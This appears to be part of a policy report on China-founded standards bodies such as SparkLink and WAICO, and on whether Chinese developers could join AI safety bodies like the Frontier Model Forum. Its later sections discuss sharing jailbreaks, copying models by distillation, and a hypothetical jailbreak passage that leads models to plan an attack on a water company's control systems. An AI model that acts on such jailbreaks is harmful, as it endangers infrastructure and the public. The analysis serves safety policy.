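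China's attempt to make WAPI an international standard also failed. China Daily (2005) reported that an international standards group had refused to discuss WAPI alongside 802.11i and had asked delegates to vote on the American-backed proposal. In 2006, ISO's national members voted for 802.11i and rejected WAPI, which survived mainly as an extra feature in phones sold in China.

Lenovo publicly supported WAPI and had a licence to use it, but it was also developing a laptop based on Intel's next Wi-Fi platform in case the government backed down, according to IT World Canada's *Despite shelving WAPI, China stands firm on chip tax*.

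### Two organisations in Beijing

The newer bodies are voluntary, and two of them mostly hold meetings and publish plans. The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual summit in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. At the first summit, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under delegates' hotel doors late at night. It called for respect for "internet sovereignty", meaning a government's right to control the internet within its borders. Some delegates objected, and the organisers left the declaration out of the closing ceremony.

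The World Internet Conference became an international organisation in July 2022, with its seat in Beijing. Five of its six founders are Chinese: Alibaba, Tencent, a research laboratory, the internet registry CNNIC and the national cyber response team CNCERT/CC. The sixth is the GSMA. The head of China's internet regulator became the conference's first chairman. The conference reported 190 members from around 40 countries (World Internet Conference, 2024), so at least 39 members, about a fifth, must be foreign, and the true share could be much higher. It has never written a standard that manufacturers must follow.

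The Global Energy Interconnection Development and Cooperation Organization (GEIDCO) is also based in Beijing. Xi Jinping proposed a global electricity grid at the United Nations in 2015, and the state-owned State Grid Corporation of China led GEIDCO's founding the following year. State Grid's chairman at the time, Liu Zhenya, became GEIDCO's first chairman. The organization promotes ultra-high-voltage lines that would carry power from deserts and windy plains to distant cities, sometimes across borders. State Grid has built more of these lines than any other company, so it would be a natural supplier if other countries decided to build them.

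### What SparkLink offers

SparkLink, also called NearLink, connects devices over short distances, such as a phone to headphones or to a car. Zignani (2026), in *As the Short-Range Wireless Evolution Continues, What Role Does SparkLink/NearLink Have*, written for the consultancy ABI Research, describes two main modes:

- **SparkLink Low Energy** competes with Bluetooth. Its first version carries up to 12 megabits per second, with delays as short as 125 microseconds.
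- **SparkLink Basic** competes with Wi-Fi. It can cut delays to 20 microseconds and keep devices synchronised to within a microsecond, which matters when several factory robots have to move together.

The alliance advertises six times Bluetooth's speed at about 60% of the power, according to 界面新闻's *星闪年出货将达2亿颗，下一步要过芯片供应关* (2026). The speed claim is plausible because Bluetooth's low-energy mode has long been limited to 2 megabits per second. But Bluetooth's engineers are working on a faster mode, so the advantage may shrink.

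SparkLink's designers also benefited from starting from scratch. Each new version of Bluetooth has to work with older devices, which makes the standard more complicated. SparkLink's versions exist side by side for different uses, and a new one doesn't have to support the old. This advantage will shrink once people own SparkLink devices and expect new ones to connect to them.

The commercial case is clearest in cars. A phone can replace a car key if the car can measure how far away the phone is. Expensive cars do this by combining Bluetooth with ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance to within centimetres. Zeng Guosong, the alliance's secretary-general, told 界面新闻 that an ultra-wideband system costs about 2,000 yuan (roughly $280) and that SparkLink comes close to its precision for half the price. According to Zignani, however, SparkLink's low-energy mode is accurate only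 to within a metre, and its centimetre-level mode relies on ultra-wideband signals. The cheaper system may still be precise enough for a car key.

### How widely is SparkLink used?

Manufacturers have put SparkLink keys in more than 30 car models, including some from Toyota's joint venture in Guangzhou. Most other products that use SparkLink are Huawei's own phones, tablets and headphones, though Chinese home appliance makers are catching up.

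Zeng puts SparkLink shipments at about 114 million chips in 2025 and expects 150 to 200 million in 2026. He also says that more chips shipped in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which would put the 2026 total above 228 million, more than he forecasts, unless shipments slow down. In August, Zignani gave a much lower figure of just over 100 million since SparkLink began, though the two may be counting different things. Both figures are far below Bluetooth's. The Bluetooth alliance expects 5.9 billion devices to ship in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Bluetooth SIG CEO Murray* (2026), and Zeng's forecast for SparkLink is around 3% of that.

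The alliance began in September 2020 with 80 members and registered as an international body in 2023. It now has more than 1,260 members, and nearly 100 of them (about 8%) are international, including the European chip makers STMicroelectronics and NXP and Taiwan's MediaTek. Zeng says Qualcomm is also in contact with the alliance. But so far all SparkLink chips come from mainland China, and he expects foreign ones in about two years.

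SparkLink has at least gained the kind of recognition that WAPI sought. In May 2025 the International Telecommunication Union included it in a global standard for wireless access, though this doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

### Did the suspensions of 2019 prompt it?

Zignani and All About Industries trace SparkLink to 2019, when US sanctions led several standards bodies to restrict Huawei. All About Industries adds that China's industry ministry later supported the project. The timing fits, since the alliance began 16 months after the US added Huawei to its Entity List, but Huawei isn't known to have cited the restrictions as a reason.

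The suspensions may not have been the only cause. Huawei never lost its place in the IEEE group that writes the Wi-Fi standard. It also had a commercial motive, because it could hope to earn patent royalties from SparkLink, as in 5G.

SparkLink also did nothing about Huawei's most serious problem in 2020, the US rules that cut off its supply of advanced chips, because a standard specifies what a chip should do but doesn't provide a way to make it. The suspensions probably made it easier for Huawei to persuade the ministry and other Chinese companies that they needed their own standard, but it is impossible to say whether Huawei would have built one anyway.

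### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Companies can't join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), because its members are countries. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty there on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong, but the United States, India, Japan and the countries of the European Union do not.

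WAICO isn't fully operating yet. Its founding treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that under the WAICO treaty, a council of all members makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the votes cast. China has one vote and no veto. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 could hold a meeting, and 18 could decide if all 26 voted. If only three ratified, two could meet and decide everything, and Magliveras warns that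 WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

WAICO plans to work only on civilian AI, including training, joint research, support for open-source software, and matching countries that want AI systems with those that can supply them. Members also intend to align their governance rules and technical standards. Annual dues will fund the organisation, and companies may donate if the council approves. Huawei or Alibaba could therefore help fund WAICO without having a vote in it.

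### Insurance, influence or service?

China probably didn't found most of these bodies as insurance against exclusion, because many of them came before the exclusions. WAPI, the Wuzhen summit and GEIDCO all existed before the US put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and WAPI dates from 2003, when nobody was trying to keep Chinese companies out of Wi-Fi. SparkLink fits the explanation better, because Huawei could go on making SparkLink devices if every foreign standards body expelled it. But SparkLink would protect Huawei only partly, because a Huawei phone still has to connect to foreign headphones and cars, and most chips that support SparkLink's low-energy mode also include Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.

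WAICO came later, as the US government tightened its controls on AI. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that China regards those controls as an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony. WAICO can offer a forum from which the US government can't exclude China, though it can't supply the advanced chips that the controls restrict.

China's wish to influence rules explains more of the cases. WAPI would have made foreign manufacturers depend on Chinese partners, and delegates at Wuzhen in 2014 were asked to endorse a declaration containing a Chinese principle. GEIDCO promotes a technology in which a Chinese company leads. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced binding rules on AI, the United Nations could hardly ignore them, because the UN's own discussions aren't heading towards a treaty.

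China has not always gained the influence it wanted. WAPI, its wireless security standard, failed abroad, and the internet still runs on standards from the IETF, not from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. When Huawei and its partners wanted to redesign the internet's protocols, they took their New IP proposal to the International Telecommunication Union, an older body that China did not found.

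China says it is serving countries that feel left out. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at its launch that AI can't be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The demand is real, given that 37 countries joined in about three weeks. Many of them have few AI engineers and little say over the companies whose systems they use. This explanation fits SparkLink much less well, because its members are mostly companies in a rich and crowded industry.

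Through WAICO, China can provide a service and gain influence at the same time. A country that gets training and cheap systems from China benefits, but it may also adopt the standards those systems follow. SESEC makes a similar point and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. One sign of the balance between service and influence will be whether WAICO also helps members buy or adapt non-Chinese systems.

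### Whose interests do these bodies serve?

Critics see the new bodies as extensions of the Chinese state. The Wire China's *From 5G to NearLink* argues that Europe is becoming dependent on SparkLink, and that this dependence is harder to detect than its earlier reliance on Huawei's 5G equipment because the technology arrives inside imported products such as phones. European organisations are also contributing to this dependence. In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA and the transport association ERTICO launched a European partner programme with Huawei and ZTE, according to the International SparkLink Alliance (2026). Wen Ku of the China Communications Standards Association gave the opening speech.

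The usual explanation is that Western-led bodies serve Western interests. Li warned of an AI "monopoly" when he proposed WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A Chinese analyst quoted by China Daily blamed WAPI's difficulties on opposition from American companies such as Intel and Broadcom. Huawei's suspensions strengthened this argument by showing that associations that called themselves international had to obey American law.

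Standards from outside China have also started inside a single company. Bluetooth, for example, began as a project at Ericsson, and five companies from Sweden, Finland, Japan and the United States founded its alliance in 1998.

Founders of technology bodies pursue their own interests everywhere, so a fairer comparison is how far outsiders can win arguments against them. Chinese companies have done so in 3GPP, where they got polar codes into 5G and won elections for chairs. Foreign companies had no comparable chance to change WAPI. It is not yet clear whether outsiders can win such arguments in SparkLink. Zignani reports a perception that Huawei, and through it China, controls SparkLink's technology, and thinks this could deter even Chinese competitors. The alliance could counter that perception by adopting a change that NXP wanted and Huawei opposed.

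### Do companies with an alternative care less about the older bodies?

In principle, a member that can leave for an alternative body has less reason to compromise, but the other members have more reason to keep it satisfied.

Huawei has shown no sign of leaving the older international bodies. In September 2025, five years after SparkLink began, it joined the board of the NFC Forum (2025), which writes the standard that lets people pay by tapping a phone. A year later, Huawei was a partner for a GSMA (2026) conference in Kuala Lumpur. Membership in the older bodies remains valuable because their standards connect billions of devices, and a company gains more by using both old and new standards than by choosing one, as Lenovo also concluded in 2004.

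The older bodies also have reasons to look after their Chinese members. The Bluetooth SIG, which runs the Bluetooth standard, has set up a China Interest Group that works mainly in Chinese. It isn't clear whether SparkLink influenced this decision, since the Asia-Pacific region already accounts for 38% of Bluetooth's more than 43,000 members, which could be reason enough.

Membership lists don't show whether a company has become less committed to an association, though. A company has a limited number of good radio engineers, and it might take their best ideas to SparkLink, where it has more control, while sending delegates to Bluetooth meetings mainly to keep informed. A fall in its technical proposals to Bluetooth might be a sign of this, but it could also happen because an older technology needs fewer proposals.

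An alternative also changes the effects of exclusion. If the Bluetooth alliance expelled Huawei today, Huawei would have a working substitute for Bluetooth in some of its products and a strong reason to persuade other Chinese companies to adopt it. Expulsion would therefore hurt Huawei less, and Bluetooth more, than it would have in 2019.

Foreign companies now have to decide whether to join bodies founded in China, as Chinese companies did with foreign ones. If Qualcomm joined SparkLink, its engineers would discuss unpublished drafts with Huawei. They would probably rely on the US export-control exemption for standards work that they use in 3GPP, which applies regardless of who founded the body.

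## Which conditions kept mixed membership alive, and do AI safety bodies have them?

Chinese companies stayed in industry associations most reliably where US law clearly let American members talk to them. Publishing the work was the simplest way to get that permission, and mutual need gave governments a reason to permit private work too. AI developers could meet these conditions for published safety practices and some testing methods, but they have no such clear permission to share confidential warnings about dangerous models. The main AI safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no Chinese members, and some of its members reportedly use it to detect copying by Chinese companies.

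### The bodies side by side

The column on duties shows whether the law makes members pass the kind of information they exchange to their own governments.

| Body | What members exchange | Published? | Who belongs | Governing law | What exclusion would cost the others | Duty to tell a home government | Outcome for Chinese members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Draft specifications | Yes | Companies, through regional partners | Laws of the partners' home countries | A rival Chinese standard | Only for product flaws | Kept full rights |
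| IETF | Internet-Drafts | Yes, at every stage | Individuals | US | Chinese proposals would go elsewhere | Only for product flaws | Kept full rights |
| ONVIF | Drafts and testing tools | Final standards only | Companies | US | Fewer compatible cameras | Only for product flaws | Three-year suspension from technical work |
| GSMA | Billing formats, fraud warnings | Mostly not | Companies | Swiss | Broken roaming | Some, for serious cyberattacks | Kept board seats |
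| World Semiconductor Council | Trade positions, pollution totals | Joint statements only | National associations | A charter among six associations | A channel to Chinese officials | None known | Kept full rights |
| FIRST | Reports of attacks and flaws | No | Response teams | US | Fewer warnings from China | Strong in China | Huawei suspended, others stayed |
| Microsoft's early-warning program | Flaws, before the patch | Only after the patch | Security companies | US, by contract | Weaker protection for Windows users in China | Strong in China | Stayed, but lost advance details |
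| WANO | Plant inspections, incidents | No | Nuclear operators | UK, and US rules on reactor technology | No view of safety at Chinese plants | Safety events, to nuclear regulators | Kept full rights |
| IATA | Audit results, flight data | Names of airlines that pass | Airlines | Canadian | Less assurance about partner airlines | Accidents, to aviation authorities | Stayed; data sharing unknown |
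| ICCA | Safety codes, some totals | Partly | Mostly national associations | Belgian | Little | Serious accidents, to local authorities | Stayed |

### Testing the conditions

**Publication** protected Chinese members well. None of these bodies restricted a Chinese company's part in technical work that the body did in public. Publishing only the finished standard wasn't enough in 2019, when ONVIF restricted Huawei. The US government has since accepted an intention to publish as sufficient, provided the technology is low-level. But the GSMA and WANO do most of their work in confidence and still kept their Chinese members, so publication isn't essential.

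**Mutual need** explains less than one might expect about which bodies kept their Chinese members. FIRST suspended Huawei even though its members relied on one another's warnings, while the World Semiconductor Council still meets every year although its members could do without one another fairly easily. Need seems to matter mainly because governments ease restrictions in response to it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security eased its rules on standards because American companies were losing influence, and its rules on warning Huawei about flaws partly because rural American carriers still used Huawei equipment.

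**Legal permission** fits the cases best. The associations that gave a reason for restricting Huawei in 2019 cited US law. The IEEE restored Huawei's reviewers within days of getting clarification, and ONVIF restored Huawei after the rules changed in 2022. The IETF concluded at once that the law allowed its work and never restricted anyone.

There are exceptions in both directions. In 2025 Microsoft reduced the information it shared with Chinese security companies, although export law didn't require it to. FIRST still has Hikvision and Dahua as members, although both are on the Entity List. Governments grant permission most readily for information that is public or harmless, so permission isn't independent of the other conditions.

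**Low sensitivity** didn't decide who stayed. The SD Association and ONVIF both restricted Huawei, although they dealt with memory cards and security cameras, which aren't very sensitive. WANO's reviewers see far more sensitive information and still include Chinese engineers. Sensitivity had more effect on what members were willing to share. Microsoft kept its Chinese partners but stopped sending them demonstration code, and the chip makers' recent joint statements leave out export controls.

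Mixed membership has survived under **indirect representation**, though the record is short. Neither the World Semiconductor Council nor ICCA has lost its Chinese association, and an executive from a company on the Entity List chaired the council's 2025 meeting. But both bodies also exchange little that anyone would want to withhold, so it is impossible to tell whether that or indirect representation protected them.

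**Outside checks** made no visible difference to membership. IATA audits its members, most of ICCA's associations rely on weaker checks, and both kept their Chinese members. Huawei passed the GSMA's audit the same year Britain banned it from 5G. Checks could still make membership more useful, although compulsory certification had no measurable effect in the studies of Responsible Care.

This comparison covers only ten bodies, and nearly all the pressure on them came from US export controls. A condition that mattered little in these cases might matter more under another kind of pressure.

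### What happened to Russian members after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought much wider sanctions from many governments. FIRST had suspended one Chinese company in 2019, but in March 2022 it suspended all its Russian and Belarusian teams. That month the European Union also ordered seven Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

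Mutual need mattered more in the Russian cases than in the Chinese ones. The EU initially spared Gazprombank, through which European companies paid for Russian gas. WANO kept Russia's nuclear operator as a member because its reactors could harm other operators' business. Russian companies mattered much less in telecoms, chips and software, so other members lost little by excluding them and would lose far more by excluding Chinese companies.

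Publication protected Huawei because US export rules exempt published information. That exemption doesn't cover US Treasury sanctions, which restrict dealings with a company whatever the subject. Anyone can read the code of Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, but in October 2024 its leaders removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of people responsible for parts of the code, citing sanctions. Huawei's engineers could go on contributing to Linux because the Treasury hasn't put Huawei under sanctions of that kind.

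An AI safety body designed around the export rules would therefore still be vulnerable to other restrictions, such as sanctions. If a war over Taiwan led the Treasury to sanction China's main AI developers, American members might have to stop working with them within days.

### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six members are American. The forum is a US non-profit, its members' representatives sit on its board, and it doesn't lobby.

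To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company needs the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of working on safety, and a clear intention to contribute, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The forum's membership page is more specific about safety. Members must publicly acknowledge that their models pose risks to society, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and have a review process that can delay a release. They must also support outside research and help fund the forum for at least three years.

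None of these criteria mentions nationality. The capability requirement wouldn't exclude the best Chinese developers either, because the Frontier Model Forum has defined a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reported that the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that competed with OpenAI's o1 only months after it came out. A Chinese applicant would probably find it harder to satisfy existing members about its safety record and intentions.

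Those members have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- **Weaknesses in models**, such as "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats to models**, such as the methods of people who try to break into them.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon.

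Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also announces a plan to try sharing information with companies outside the forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but doesn't name any.

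### Are members using it against Chinese copying?

Developers can build a capable model cheaply by asking a better model many questions and training the new one on the answers. They call this distillation, and they often do it with their own models. American companies call it adversarial distillation when a competitor does it in breach of the owner's terms of service.

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect such copying. The fuller version in The Star, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), adds that OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. OpenAI's confirmation makes the report credible, but there is no public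 account of what the companies exchange.

The Frontier Model Forum might regard copying as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation*, also from February 2026, warns that copying may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that efforts to secure American infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. Neither Meserole's testimony nor the forum's May 2026 brief lists copying among the subjects on which members share information. Copying might count as a threat to models, but the agreement's published categories don't mention it.

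The companies also have a commercial motive. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. An agreement limited to safety could therefore also protect its members' sales.

China's government rejects the accusation. After several US agencies issued an advisory in September 2026, its commerce ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Two months later, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown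 rivals*).

This dispute makes Chinese membership much harder to arrange. Mobile operators can share fraud warnings with China Mobile because the fraudsters are outsiders. A Chinese developer that joined the forum would take part in discussions about how to catch companies like itself.

### Commitments without a shared body

Chinese developers have made safety promises, but mostly separately from American developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to decide which risks would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Singer reports that the organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, added their names later. The US put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but this didn't affect its signature,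 because a public promise doesn't require anyone to send Zhipu anything.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. These resemble the Seoul text closely enough that Singer thinks it inspired them. Under both, companies promise to attack their own models to find dangers, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up safety teams. The Chinese text has more on data protection and open-source models, and puts less weight on limits that a model shouldn't cross.

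A research institute under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer sees the ministry's backing as a reason to take the commitments seriously. That backing could also worry a foreign partner, because the ministry collects reports of software flaws.

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at a summit in Paris in February 2025. When President Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting there on 9 November 2026, it produced a new declaration, the Paris Call, which no Chinese company is known to have signed. Official lists of the signatories differ:

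| List | Countries | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), 9 November | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI |
| Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), 10 November | Nine: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI |

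The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not Sakana AI's disappearance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, the United States, Google and Meta hadn't signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The absence of Chinese names therefore can't be explained simply by a split between China and the West.

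The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in a common format. They were much more tentative about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information about serious ones and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". According to Stanciuc, the French campaign group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. That weakness might make it easier for a Chinese company to sign, but signing would not give it access to anyone else's warnings.

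### What could Chinese and American developers do together?

Published practices are the easiest place to start. By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. Chinese developers can already read these but do not help write them. The Agentic AI Foundation shows that a more open arrangement is possible in AI. Ant Group and Shanghai Droi Technology joined it in the same quarter as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the US Commerce Department, the department that runs the Entity List. The foundation's standards are public, so its members have much the same legal protection as 3GPP's members.

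Methods for evaluating models are harder to share, because some tests are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain useful instructions. A test also loses its value if a developer trains a model on the questions. The forum's members have used their agreement to build test data on biological and cyber risks, and the forum considers some material of this kind too sensitive to release. A mixed body could publish the method, the scoring rules and harmless examples, and let each country's testers write their own dangerous questions.

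Joint testing might also fit within the export exemption for standards. One commenter on the US rules told the Bureau of Industry and Security about "plugfests", private events where competitors connect unreleased products to see whether they work together. The bureau agreed with most of the comments it grouped with this one but didn't mention plugfests in its reply. If plugfests qualify, AI developers could argue that testing unreleased models against a published safety standard does too, at least when the technology is low-level, though nobody seems to have tried this argument.

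Incident sharing has the worst record of any function AI bodies want. FIRST suspended Huawei over it, and Microsoft now sends Chinese companies less information. Microsoft's solution could work for AI. Members in countries with strict reporting duties would get a general warning once a fix is ready. Chinese developers would learn less than other members, and might see little reason to report their own failures.

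AI developers have nothing like WANO's regular peer reviews. The nearest thing is a 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. A Chinese company would have trouble joining such an exchange, because testing a model thoroughly means collecting thousands of its answers, which is also how one copies it. Americans can more easily examine Chinese models that anyone may download, without the developer's consent. But only a visit would show whether the developer protects its systems from theft or listens to staff who raise concerns, and a visitor might also see how it trains its models.

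Audits avoid much of this problem because other members see only the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that a certifier can use the standards exemption even if it doesn't belong to the body that wrote the standard. A laboratory could therefore test American and Chinese models against the same published standard, as long as any technology American developers gave it met the exemption's conditions. Developers would first have to agree on the standard, and then on a laboratory that both governments would trust. The US telecoms regulator has already voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries.

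### One warning under three sets of rules

Suppose an American developer finds a passage of text that switches off its model's safeguards, so that the model will plan an attack on a water company's control systems. The passage also works on several competitors' models, including two Chinese ones. The developer wants to warn every member of a hypothetical mixed safety body. One of the body's two Chinese members is on the Entity List, as Zhipu is, and the other isn't.

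Under US export rules, the part of this warning that only reports that a serious weakness exists probably contains no "technology" in the legal sense, so the developer can send it to everyone. The part that explains how the model's training caused the weakness is much closer to technology for developing a product. The listed company would need a licence to receive even low-level technology, while the unlisted one usually wouldn't need one unless the technology was on the control list.

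The status of the passage itself is unsettled, because it could count as a mere example of bad input or as information about how to build safeguards. The control list has an exception for disclosing flaws to people who can fix them, but only from certain controls on hacking technology. The exception doesn't remove the separate licence requirement for a listed company.

The exemption for standards might not help either, because the developer is reporting a danger rather than working on a standard. The developer could avoid the export rules by posting the passage on a public website, but attackers would find it there too. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under export and competition law, which suggests that even the forum's American members are unsure what they may share.

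**Chinese reporting law** may require each Chinese developer that receives the warning to tell the industry ministry within two days about the weakness in its own model. It is unsettled whether the 2021 rules on software flaws, which set that deadline, apply to jailbreaks. The rules date from before chatbots were common, and a jailbreak isn't the usual kind of coding mistake. A cautious company would probably report it anyway after what happened to Alibaba Cloud, which would give the ministry a method that also worked on American models.

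If a Chinese developer had found the weakness, the only foreigners it could warn early would be the makers of the affected products. Because this passage works on several companies' models, the developer could argue that each of those companies is a maker. But it would have to test every member's model to find out which members it may warn.

Chinese members would have a similar worry about Washington. Many American developers have voluntary channels to the US government, according to Meserole, so a Chinese company's report might reach American officials even if no law required the developers to pass it on.

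**Competition law** is the least troublesome of the three for the warning itself. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Their statement didn't address AI models, but describing an attack on one similarly reveals little about prices or plans. The risk grows if members discuss how to respond. Agreeing to delay new models until everyone has fixed the weakness might be sensible for safety, but a regulator could treat it as an agreement between competitors to hold back products. Leaving out the Chinese members could also lead to a complaint that the others used safety as an excuse to harm a rival.

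The developer's lawyers would probably let it send the bare warning to everyone at once. They would probably also let it send the passage to the American members, and perhaps to the unlisted Chinese one. The listed company would have to wait for a licence or find the passage itself, and its users would stay exposed until then.

### Would an AI accident hurt every developer?

Some AI accidents could turn the public against every developer, as Chernobyl turned it against nuclear operators. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, people in both countries could die no matter who had built the model, and governments might restrict the whole industry.

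AI models also share weaknesses in a way that reactors of different designs don't. In 2023 researchers experimenting on openly available models found strings of text that also broke the safeguards of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. American and Chinese products have since become more closely connected. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, so a flaw in a Chinese model can become an American company's problem. And if copied models lose their safeguards, as the forum warns, American developers should want Chinese developers to know how to restore them.

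One argument against sharing safety knowledge is that AI developers compete with one another and, unlike nuclear operators, can gain customers from a rival's accident. For example, an accident involving a Chinese model might lead the US government to ban Chinese models, which would help American companies. Safety knowledge can also improve a product, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. If a developer shares a test that reveals a dangerous skill, a rival may learn from it how to bring that skill out.

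Some Americans also see a military danger. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese developers who copy American models avoid the cost of making them safe, and that the copied capabilities could reach China's armed forces. Anyone who accepts this argument is likely to see safety advice to those developers as further help to a rival.

Which side is right depends partly on what members would share. A warning that an attack works on many models mainly helps the recipient protect its users, whereas advice on training could help it catch up. The motive for sharing such warnings may resemble the nuclear industry's, but the warnings are easier to misuse. An engineer who learns about a faulty pump in Guangdong can't use that knowledge to damage a reactor in Georgia, while a jailbreak, like an unpatched software flaw, works for anyone who has it until developers block it.

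The motive is also untested. No AI accident has yet turned the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power, so developers can only guess whether customers and governments would blame one company, one country or every developer.
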